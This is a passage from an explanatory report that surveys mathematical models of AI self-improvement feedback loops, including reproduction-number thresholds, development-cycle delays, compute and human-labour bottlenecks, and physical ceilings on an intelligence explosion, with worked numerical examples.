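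Their rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the loops together and compare the total with 1. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the pace of improvement by 0.6%. It also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.7%, so the core loop contributes 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. Adding the direct 0.6 gives 0.95, so a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace by slightly less than 1%, and percentage growth gradually slows. If better tools for running experiments raised the 0.7 to 0.9, the total would be 1.05 and growth would accelerate without any increase in outside inputs.

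Applying this rule to Jones's equation gives the earlier result. The core loop contributes λ, because AI labour rises by the same percentage as efficiency. The total is 1−β+λ, which exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

Cunningham and colleagues also write the rule as a product of three terms: the "return to R&D" (λ/β), the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. The product must be greater than 1. In the example with a total of 0.95, suppose research effort rises by 1% for each 1% rise in capability. The return to R&D is then 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, well above Eth and Davidson's threshold. But capability rises by only half as much as efficiency, so the product is 0.875 and the process has no momentum. An estimate of λ/β is therefore not enough, because the gains also have to reach the systems that do the research.

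A company could automate all of its research and still have a total below 1, so full automation does not guarantee momentum, although some people have treated it as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. In principle, a company could also pass 1 while people still did part of the work. The total applies only to the present moment, since any of the elasticities may change as the technology advances.

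### Speed is a poor guide to momentum

A similar condition appears in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which treats a small improvement much as an epidemiologist treats an infection and asks whether it reproduces itself. The reproduction number is:

*reproduction number = feedback gain × surviving share ÷ hardening*

The feedback gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The surviving share is the part of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. Hardening is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, they fade, as the chain reaction did in Fermi's uranium pile when k was below 1.

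Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, but only half of that benefit survives, and it also makes further progress 6% harder. The reproduction number is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the company gets better at testing its models' ideas and using the good ones, so that 80% of the benefit survives, the number rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. The company gains momentum without a more capable model. A very capable model may still add little if most of its work fails the tests or never gets into its successor.

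Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps are equal percentage gains. If λ and β stay constant and the whole benefit survives, his reproduction number is λ/β. His version is useful because it separates the strength of the feedback from the overall speed of research. In his basic model, a tenfold increase in research speed brings both the benefits of improvements and the harder problems ten times as fast, so the two effects cancel and the reproduction number stays the same.

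Imagine a rich laboratory whose first doubling takes three months, with each later doubling taking 10% longer than the last. A poorer laboratory takes 12 months for its first doubling, but each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After two years, the rich laboratory has completed six doublings and the poorer one has completed two. Only the poorer laboratory has momentum, though anyone watching at that point would conclude that the rich one was heading for an explosion. The poorer laboratory would catch up after nearly eight years, when both had completed 15 doublings.

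Feedback can be important even without momentum. Eth and Davidson consider an AI whose first doubling takes a month and whose r is 0.7, so that each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Its software would become about 30 times better in slightly under a year. They guess that leading AI systems were improving by a similar amount each year in 2025, but here the improvement would require no extra hardware and would start from systems that were already very capable.

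Burtsev's simulations show the same thing over a longer period. He set the pace so that, without feedback, AI would reach a level he labels artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 24 years and superintelligence in 96. When he added feedback that always stayed below the threshold, AI reached these levels in about 21 and 74 years. When he made the feedback gain six times as large, AI reached them in about 13 and 25 years, even though the reproduction number rose only slightly above 1 and fell back below it well before AGI. He based the 24 years loosely on expert surveys and made up the feedback strengths, so none of these times is a forecast.

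A process that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary fast progress, because it accelerates only very slightly at first. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring the feedback gain and the hardening over several development cycles, because the slope of a benchmark graph can't separate them. A delay before each improvement takes effect doesn't move the threshold, but it limits how fast the process can accelerate.

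### Weak loops can combine

A group of laboratories can also have momentum when none of them has it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7. A one-point improvement in either leads to 0.7 points in the next round, then 0.49, and so on toward zero. Now suppose they publish their work and hire each other's staff, so that each point in one laboratory also leads to 0.4 points in the other. One point in the first laboratory then leads to 0.7 points there and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 1.1. The total is 1.21 in the following round and keeps growing by 10% a round.

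Each laboratory has to help the other. If the first laboratory helped the second but got no help back, its own improvements would still fade, and the second's would eventually fade too. In this example, the two laboratories pass the threshold only if the product of the two transfer rates exceeds 0.09, the square of the 0.3 that each laboratory falls short by. Transfer rates of 0.4 in both directions are enough, because their product is 0.16, but rates of 0.9 in one direction and 0.05 in the other are not, because their product is only 0.045.

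Burtsev proves the general result for any number of laboratories, assuming for simplicity that improvements spread without delay. He lists every laboratory's effect on itself and on the others in a table. From this he calculates the factor by which improvements eventually grow or shrink each round, called the spectral radius or dominant eigenvalue.

Burtsev also simulated three laboratories that were each below the threshold but shared much of their progress. They took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. In another simulation, where the leading laboratory started exactly at the threshold and the three shared little, this took 6.1 years. The laboratories that shared more were faster even though they had 20% less research effort and a longer delay before improvements took effect. He invented the amounts of sharing, so the simulations can't show whether real companies share enough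 to have this effect. But they show that measuring each company separately could miss industry-wide momentum, which would fit Hanson's picture of progress spread across many innovators.

Different kinds of research can reinforce each other in the same way. For instance, better AI software could help engineers design better chips, and better chips could run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

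The economic loop can also operate within a single company. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. In their version of the condition that includes economic loops, suppose the core loop contributes 0.7, revenue spent on training compute and data adds 0.2, and revenue spent on research compute adds another 0.2. The total is then 1.1, which passes the threshold. Chips bought with money the models earned are part of the loop here, while chips from an unrelated source are still an outside input.

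Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. The six-year figure is weak evidence about when an explosion might happen, because the model is simplified and assumes that software research is fully automated from the start. The simulation is better evidence that a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter when software research is already automated. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than those within AI research, so an economy could pass the threshold some time before anyone noticed the acceleration.

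## How much does the length of each development cycle matter?

In the equations of the previous section, every small gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to test an idea, train a model that uses it and deploy that model before the gain can speed up further research. Ord argues that this delay, called the generation time, changes which kinds of growth are possible.

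He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound gets louder on every trip round the circuit. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second. The volume rises in steps that people often can't hear, so a smooth curve describes it well enough. The steps in AI development, however, can last months or years.

### Infinity needs ever shorter cycles

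An AI system that starts with a score of 2 and gains the square of its score in every cycle would go from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each cycle takes six months, this takes two years. After ten years the score would have more than 400,000 digits, but it would still be finite, because only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In a continuous equation with the same rule, the score reaches infinity after three months, before the first cycle would have ended.

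The same reasoning applies if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. For singular growth, they have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord states this as a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability they bring. Growth is singular if, and only if, both of these hold:

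*T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time*

*ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … adds up to infinity*

Larger gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. If the cycles take 12 months, then 12/2, 12/3, 12/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so growth is not singular even if capability rises by an astronomical factor each time. If the cycles shrank only slightly faster, with the nth taking 12/n^1.01 months, even modest gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would produce singular growth, because they would add up to infinity in a finite time.

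That tiny change makes less practical difference than it seems. The first thousand cycles would take about 90 months under the first rule and 87 under the second, which would lead to a singularity only after a century.

The theorem also explains why a falling doubling time is not enough for capability to become infinite in finite time. If capability doubles in one six-month cycle, quadruples in the next and rises sixteenfold in the third, its doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. But each cycle takes six months, so capability is finite at any given date. The 64-month date for infinity in the previous section holds only if gains feed back into research without delay.

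### Solomonoff's shrinking cycles

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers run on computers and work to double the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so they finish the next one in half the time. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

Now add a floor of three months, perhaps because factories cannot produce a new generation of chips any sooner.

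| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Date with no floor | Date with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 16 times | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 48 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.3 months | 51 months |
| 9 | 512 times | 47.9 months | 60 months |

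The fourth doubling takes exactly three months, so the process reaches the floor at 45 months. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is fast but ordinary exponential growth. At 48 months, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 32 times as fast as they were at the start, and each doubling takes an eighth as long as the first.

Hans Moravec later found that speed does not have to grow exponentially to produce a singularity. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, all the generation times add up to just over 39 months. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord finds these models instructive but impractical, because sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital, and because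 new chips take time to make.

### Growth between exponential and singular

Once cycles can't get any shorter, the gain per cycle determines the shape of the curve. A fixed amount per cycle gives a straight line, and a fixed percentage gives an exponential. If the percentage keeps rising without limit, growth is faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

Growth at a rate of A × log A is of this last kind. At equal intervals, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, with the number of zeros doubling each time. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. In a continuous model, such growth falls in a narrow range between exponential and singular, and Ord accepts that duplicated effort or harder ideas could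 easily push a process out of that range. If cycles have a minimum length, such growth becomes the normal result whenever percentage gains keep rising.

He considers it plausible, however, that each cycle would bring roughly the same percentage gain. An explosion would then have four phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle. Once the cycle reaches its minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster, at the pace of machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

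In this account, progress accelerates because the cycles get shorter, so the acceleration ends just as progress reaches its highest speed. This assumes that each cycle brings the same percentage gain, for which Ord has no direct evidence. If improvements got harder to find faster than AI systems got better at finding them, each cycle would bring a smaller percentage gain, and growth would slow even before reaching the ceiling.

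### How quickly can a delayed loop accelerate?

Burtsev calculates how much a delay restrains a loop that already has momentum. If the reproduction number is R and the feedback takes a time τ (tau) to return, the extra gain that comes from a small improvement cannot grow faster than this:

*maximum growth rate of the extra gain = ln(R) ÷ τ*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 1.5 and τ is six months, the limit is about 0.81 a year, and the extra gain takes about ten months to double. A company can get closer to this limit by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, but it can't pass it without raising R or shortening the cycle. Shortening the cycle to three months would reduce the doubling time to about five months. Burtsev uses six months in his main simulations because it seems plausible, so the example illustrates the limit rather than measuring it.

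Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive the same expression from Jones's equation. In their version, the size of the AI workforce depends on AI's efficiency some months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on its efficiency now. They prove that any fixed delay prevents singular growth, however far λ exceeds β.

With a three-month delay and a λ/β of about 1.39, the total number of efficiency doublings eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI that had doubled in efficiency 40 times would reach 80 doublings after 6.4 months and 160 after about 13. A delay can therefore prevent efficiency from becoming infinite in finite time but still allow growth far faster than exponential. The proof does not cover systems in which some gains also feed back instantly, and this gap matters because AI development contains loops of very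 different lengths.

### What sets the length of a real cycle?

Ord's examples of development cycles range from seconds to decades. The shortest cycles change a model's scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and organizes its work. Improvements to pretraining, the long first stage of training, take months to have an effect. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fast cycles cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so a model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improved.

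Hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which defines an explosion as years of progress within months. AI could design better chips for existing factories. That would avoid the wait for a new production process, but the factories would still have to make the chips.

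Software improvements can be put to use much sooner, but they have delays of their own. Eth and Davidson point out that training a system from scratch takes months and that better algorithms often require expensive experiments. Faster AI researchers could plan the next experiment sooner, but they would still have to wait for the current one to finish if the next depended on its result.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, estimates that a leading training run takes about three months and that the gap between one leading model and the next is one to two years. Its central guess is that, if models did not need retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast.

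To make the whole cycle twice as fast, a company also has to halve the training time. It can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half as long if enough of the training can run in parallel. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer, because it requires six doublings instead of five. Retraining causes the largest delay, proportionally, in the most explosive scenarios. In an extreme case, a company that would have needed one doubling needs two.

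This estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over the research. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which software was already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025 but the first training run was still long. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace of software research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
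|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The lower rows also assume a shorter first doubling, so they are more extreme in two ways. Retraining makes the process last at least twice as long with a 30-day first run and more than three times as long with a 100-day one. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to about a month or companies can get large gains without retraining from scratch.

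One way to get such gains is to keep refining the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues also mention this but say it is unclear how far it could go. They add that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI progress.

The reply to the retraining objection therefore works only while training can keep getting shorter. Ten halvings would cut a 100-day run to less than two and a half hours. If software efficiency doubled six times per halving, software would end up about a billion billion times as efficient as at the start. Some other limit would very probably have ended the acceleration before then, so the need to retrain looks like a good reason to doubt singular growth but a weak reason to rule out a shorter burst.

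### What could measurements show?

Whether growth is singular depends on the loop's entire future, so measurements so far can't settle the question without an assumption about how the trend will continue. Cycles of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months fit Solomonoff's original model and the version with a minimum cycle length equally well. If monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% continued in the same pattern, capability would be finite at every date, though the early figures may look like the approach to a singularity.

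Ord still counts measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests regulators could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would show whether cycles were getting shorter, but not how short they could become.

Observers who already know what steady and accelerating progress would look like can test which one is happening, but the result may come very late. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, in a model with no delay. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them to tell the two patterns apart with a 5% chance of error. In the paper's illustration, that takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles capability,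 the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months to arrive, leaving less than two months before the singularity. People outside an AI company see far less than this observer does.

Progress can be dangerously fast without reaching a singularity. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of human-pace progress every year. That would already meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

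## Which shortages and limits could end the acceleration?

A self-improvement loop can have momentum at first and lose it later. Jones's equation doesn't show this possibility when λ and β are constant. AI systems doing research need chips for their experiments, data for training and, for now, people to do the tasks they can't. If any of these grows too slowly, extra AI labour achieves less and less.

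### Compute for experiments

AI researchers mostly find out what works by trying it, and every trial uses compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note, presents a debate about whether this would limit progress. A sceptic argues that beyond some point, adding more AI systems to design experiments doesn't help, because the company can't run all the experiments. An advocate replies that perfectly planned experiments would still allow a very fast pace. The sceptic answers that each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, so with a fixed stock of chips even that pace would fall.

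Economists often describe shortages like this with a CES production function, which stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". It gives the output from two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is:

*pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

All three quantities start at 1, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and labour^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, leaving only the compute term. With compute fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as AI labour increases.

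| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The rows still differ little after a tenfold increase in labour, so a company's early experience would be weak evidence about its ceiling. The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not capability. Research at 32 times the starting pace could still produce an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, but it would no longer have momentum, because more labour could barely raise the pace while ideas kept getting harder to find.

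Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition for explosive growth, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the earlier condition, that λ must exceed β, still holds. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work counts, so with equal weights λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

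### Can AI labour replace compute?

According to Forethought, estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. With equal weights, that would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed.

Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover additional workers but not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize to make better use of whatever is plentiful. AI systems might reorganize research in weeks. AI researchers could also stop bad experiments early or learn more from small ones,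 which has no clear equivalent in manufacturing.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't provide a better estimate. Forethought guesses that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The ceiling also depends on giving the two inputs equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 would be about 8 instead of 32.

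Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution in AI companies directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. With this method, they estimated σ at 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

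They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so research might need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Using the number of such experiments as the input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

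A company's growing share of spending on compute doesn't show whether compute can substitute for researchers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger. An experiment at 1% of the largest run's size then costs ten times as much as before. The company may be buying more compute because it is cheaper, which suggests substitution, or it may be paying more for experiments because its staff can't replace them.

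The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had research compute data only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. But if the first model were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

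Forethought had already argued that progress does not depend on near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

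This is a strong reply to the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but the same decade offers the sceptic another argument. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms may have depended on that growth. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with this formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

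*capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T*

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs only because they were planning large runs. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different methods.

Forethought puts the chance of a very large software explosion at 10–40% after accounting for compute bottlenecks. It defines this as effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without additional hardware. A better estimate would probably need experiments inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make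 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Human work and data

People can be a bottleneck in the same way if AI systems do most research tasks but not all of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

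Tadepalli divides research into tasks that complement one another. People must do some of them, and AI can do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output has a ceiling:

*highest output = output of the human researchers alone ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))*

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. The ceiling is about 6 times what the human researchers would produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If tasks could not replace one another at all, the ceilings would be 2 and 10 times.

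Automating more tasks raises this ceiling but doesn't supply the labour to reach it. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute for AI systems to do the work of 900 more. Total output can't exceed that of 1,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI can do. The company also needs more efficient AI, so that the same chips can do more work.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore has two conditions in this model, and both of these must be greater than 1:

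*efficiency returns = λ × η ÷ β*

*capability returns = λ × μ ÷ ((1−σ) × β)*

When AI technology improves by 1%, research output per unit of compute rises by η (eta) percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) percent. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, η is 0.6 and μ is 0.1. Efficiency returns are 1.2, but capability returns are only about 0.5, so the remaining human work eventually slows progress down. If μ were 0.2, capability returns would be just above 1 and the acceleration could continue. AI never takes over every task in this model, but the share left to people can shrink fast enough that it doesn't stop the acceleration.

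Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 and efficiency returns at 1.07, with wide 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. This suggests that slow growth in efficiency is more likely to end the acceleration than leftover human tasks are. But the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so 49% is not an overall probability of an explosion.

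Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of training text. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, since a company can remove the bad text only once. It may be easier to keep supplying practice tasks for later training, and AI systems could help design them. Ord adds that the available data contains little about some fields, especially those that depend on knowledge people can't easily put into words. This may be a smaller problem for AI research, because AI companies can record their own work and generate much of the data they need.

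### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that stalls on the parts AI doesn't improve. Suppose training a model requires two processes and their compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

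*1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂*

Suppose two processes each use 50 units of compute. If AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55 and overall efficiency rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement in the second process lowers the total only to 50.5, a further gain of about 9%. However good the second process becomes, overall efficiency can't double unless the first improves too. The arithmetic is the same as in the CES formula with a ρ of −1.

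At the start of this example, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that process has improved tenfold, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, and after a further tenfold improvement, by only 0.01%. The feedback loop can therefore start above the threshold and fall below it, even if AI remains just as good at improving the second process.

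A spurt can also end because one process has little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a company can check the results cheaply, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, which are expensive to test. If so, the first observed acceleration may come from the easiest parts of the work. Progress would pick up again if AI began to improve the harder parts.

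### Ceilings on the whole process

AI capability may have an upper limit even if no input runs short. Ord separates several possible limits, which could be at very different levels. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. A second is how much intelligence can achieve with the available resources, which for a long time would mean the energy of one star. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach theirs far below that of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills. Progress could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process.

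Ord adds a damping term to show how growth might end. For exponential growth, the equation becomes:

*rate of change of A = k × A − k × A² ÷ K*

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Percentage growth is 10% slower than it would otherwise be when A is a tenth of K, and 50% slower when A is half of K. Ord suggests damping might also come from the system's growing size and complexity, which could stop progress well before the system was optimal.

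Burtsev proves that momentum ends near any finite limit, as long as the feedback from each improvement stays bounded. His reproduction number is the feedback that survives divided by hardening, and hardening rises towards infinity as capability approaches the limit. In his main example, hardening is 2/(1−x), where x is the fraction of the distance to the limit that AI has covered. If the surviving feedback stays at 6, the reproduction number is 3 at the start, 1.5 halfway and 0.3 at nine-tenths. It falls below 1 after two-thirds of the distance, so momentum ends well before capability stops rising.

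The theorem doesn't show where the limit is, and Burtsev applies it to one research paradigm at a time. A new architecture or training method could move the limit further away and restore momentum. Acceleration could then come in several bursts, with slower periods between them.

### How much room is left?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much AI could improve through three loops before it reached physical limits. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. The table shows the remaining room for improvement, measured in effective compute. The percentages are rough guesses that ignore human obstacles such as regulation.

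| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold |

The software figure is based on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts would need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore provide five factors of ten, and the report's guess that another seven might be possible beyond that is especially uncertain. For chips, about a hundredfold improvement looks possible with current technology, and the rest would require approaching a physical limit on energy efficiency. Chip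 production could grow another billionfold if people captured all of the sun's energy from space.

Effective compute had recently been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, the software loop would reach a trillionfold increase, and run out of room, in 12 years. Software alone could therefore drive an intelligence explosion, but perhaps produce not much more than a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

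### When chips relieve the shortage

The hardware loops could supply the compute that the software loop lacks. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so ten times as much compute would raise a ceiling of 32 to 320. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish a software explosion from an AI-technology explosion, which also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion, which needs more chip factories as well. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the first two loops and 90% with all three.

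The hardware loops would help only slowly at first. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist might take about a year. If the software loop stalled after six months, progress could slow for some time before the hardware loops made up for it.

Burtsev supposes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that physical capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If capacity is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it still has to grow fiftyfold, which takes about 16 years. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same increase would take a little over three years. A compute shortage could therefore delay superintelligence by a few years or many, depending on how long the chip industry could keep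 growing that fast.

Davidson and colleagues consider three paths fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and better chips are not enough, and progress accelerates slowly as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and the hardware loops drive the acceleration later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold and produces technology that shortens the hardware delays, so progress hardly pauses. Because acceleration could resume as it does on the bumpy path, a slowdown would be poor evidence that an intelligence explosion was over for good.

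### Deliberate halts

People can also interrupt the process on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. These cancellations are small compared with the industry's growth, but they show that people outside AI companies can restrict the supply of compute.

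Blocking new data centres would mainly affect the hardware loops. A software explosion would run on existing chips, so stopping it would require a decision by the companies that controlled those chips or by a government with power over them. Ord mentions several possible rules, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some forms of self-improvement.

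A pause in software research, unlike a physical limit, ends when people decide to lift it. If chip factories kept working during the pause, a company could resume research with more compute than it had before. The pause could therefore delay an explosion without weakening the feedback loop that drives it, and might even let that loop accelerate further.

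## Is there a single scale on which the system gets better?

To say that an AI system keeps improving in one direction, we have to be able to compare any two versions and say which is better. The growth models in the previous sections assume we can, because they describe the system with a single number, usually its efficiency. A single number also rules out cycles, in which each version beats the one before it but the first beats the last. But real systems have many abilities, and a new version may gain in some and lose in others.

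Suppose one version of a model scores 80 at writing code and 50 at judging experiments, while another scores 65 and 70. If both abilities count equally, the second version is better, averaging 67.5 to the first's 65. If code counts twice as much as judgement, the first is better, averaging 70 to the second's 67 or so. A version that scored 85 and 75 would beat both under any weights. So the choice of weights matters only when a successor gains in one ability and loses in another.

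Ord notes that researchers have no agreed way to weight abilities. They also disagree about whether intelligence consists of abilities. Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities. On that view, a model that scored slightly higher than its predecessor but needed ten times as much training data could be less intelligent.

Burtsev avoids the general question by measuring capability on a fixed list of tasks. For each task, he takes the lowest cost at which AI can do it with an acceptable error rate:

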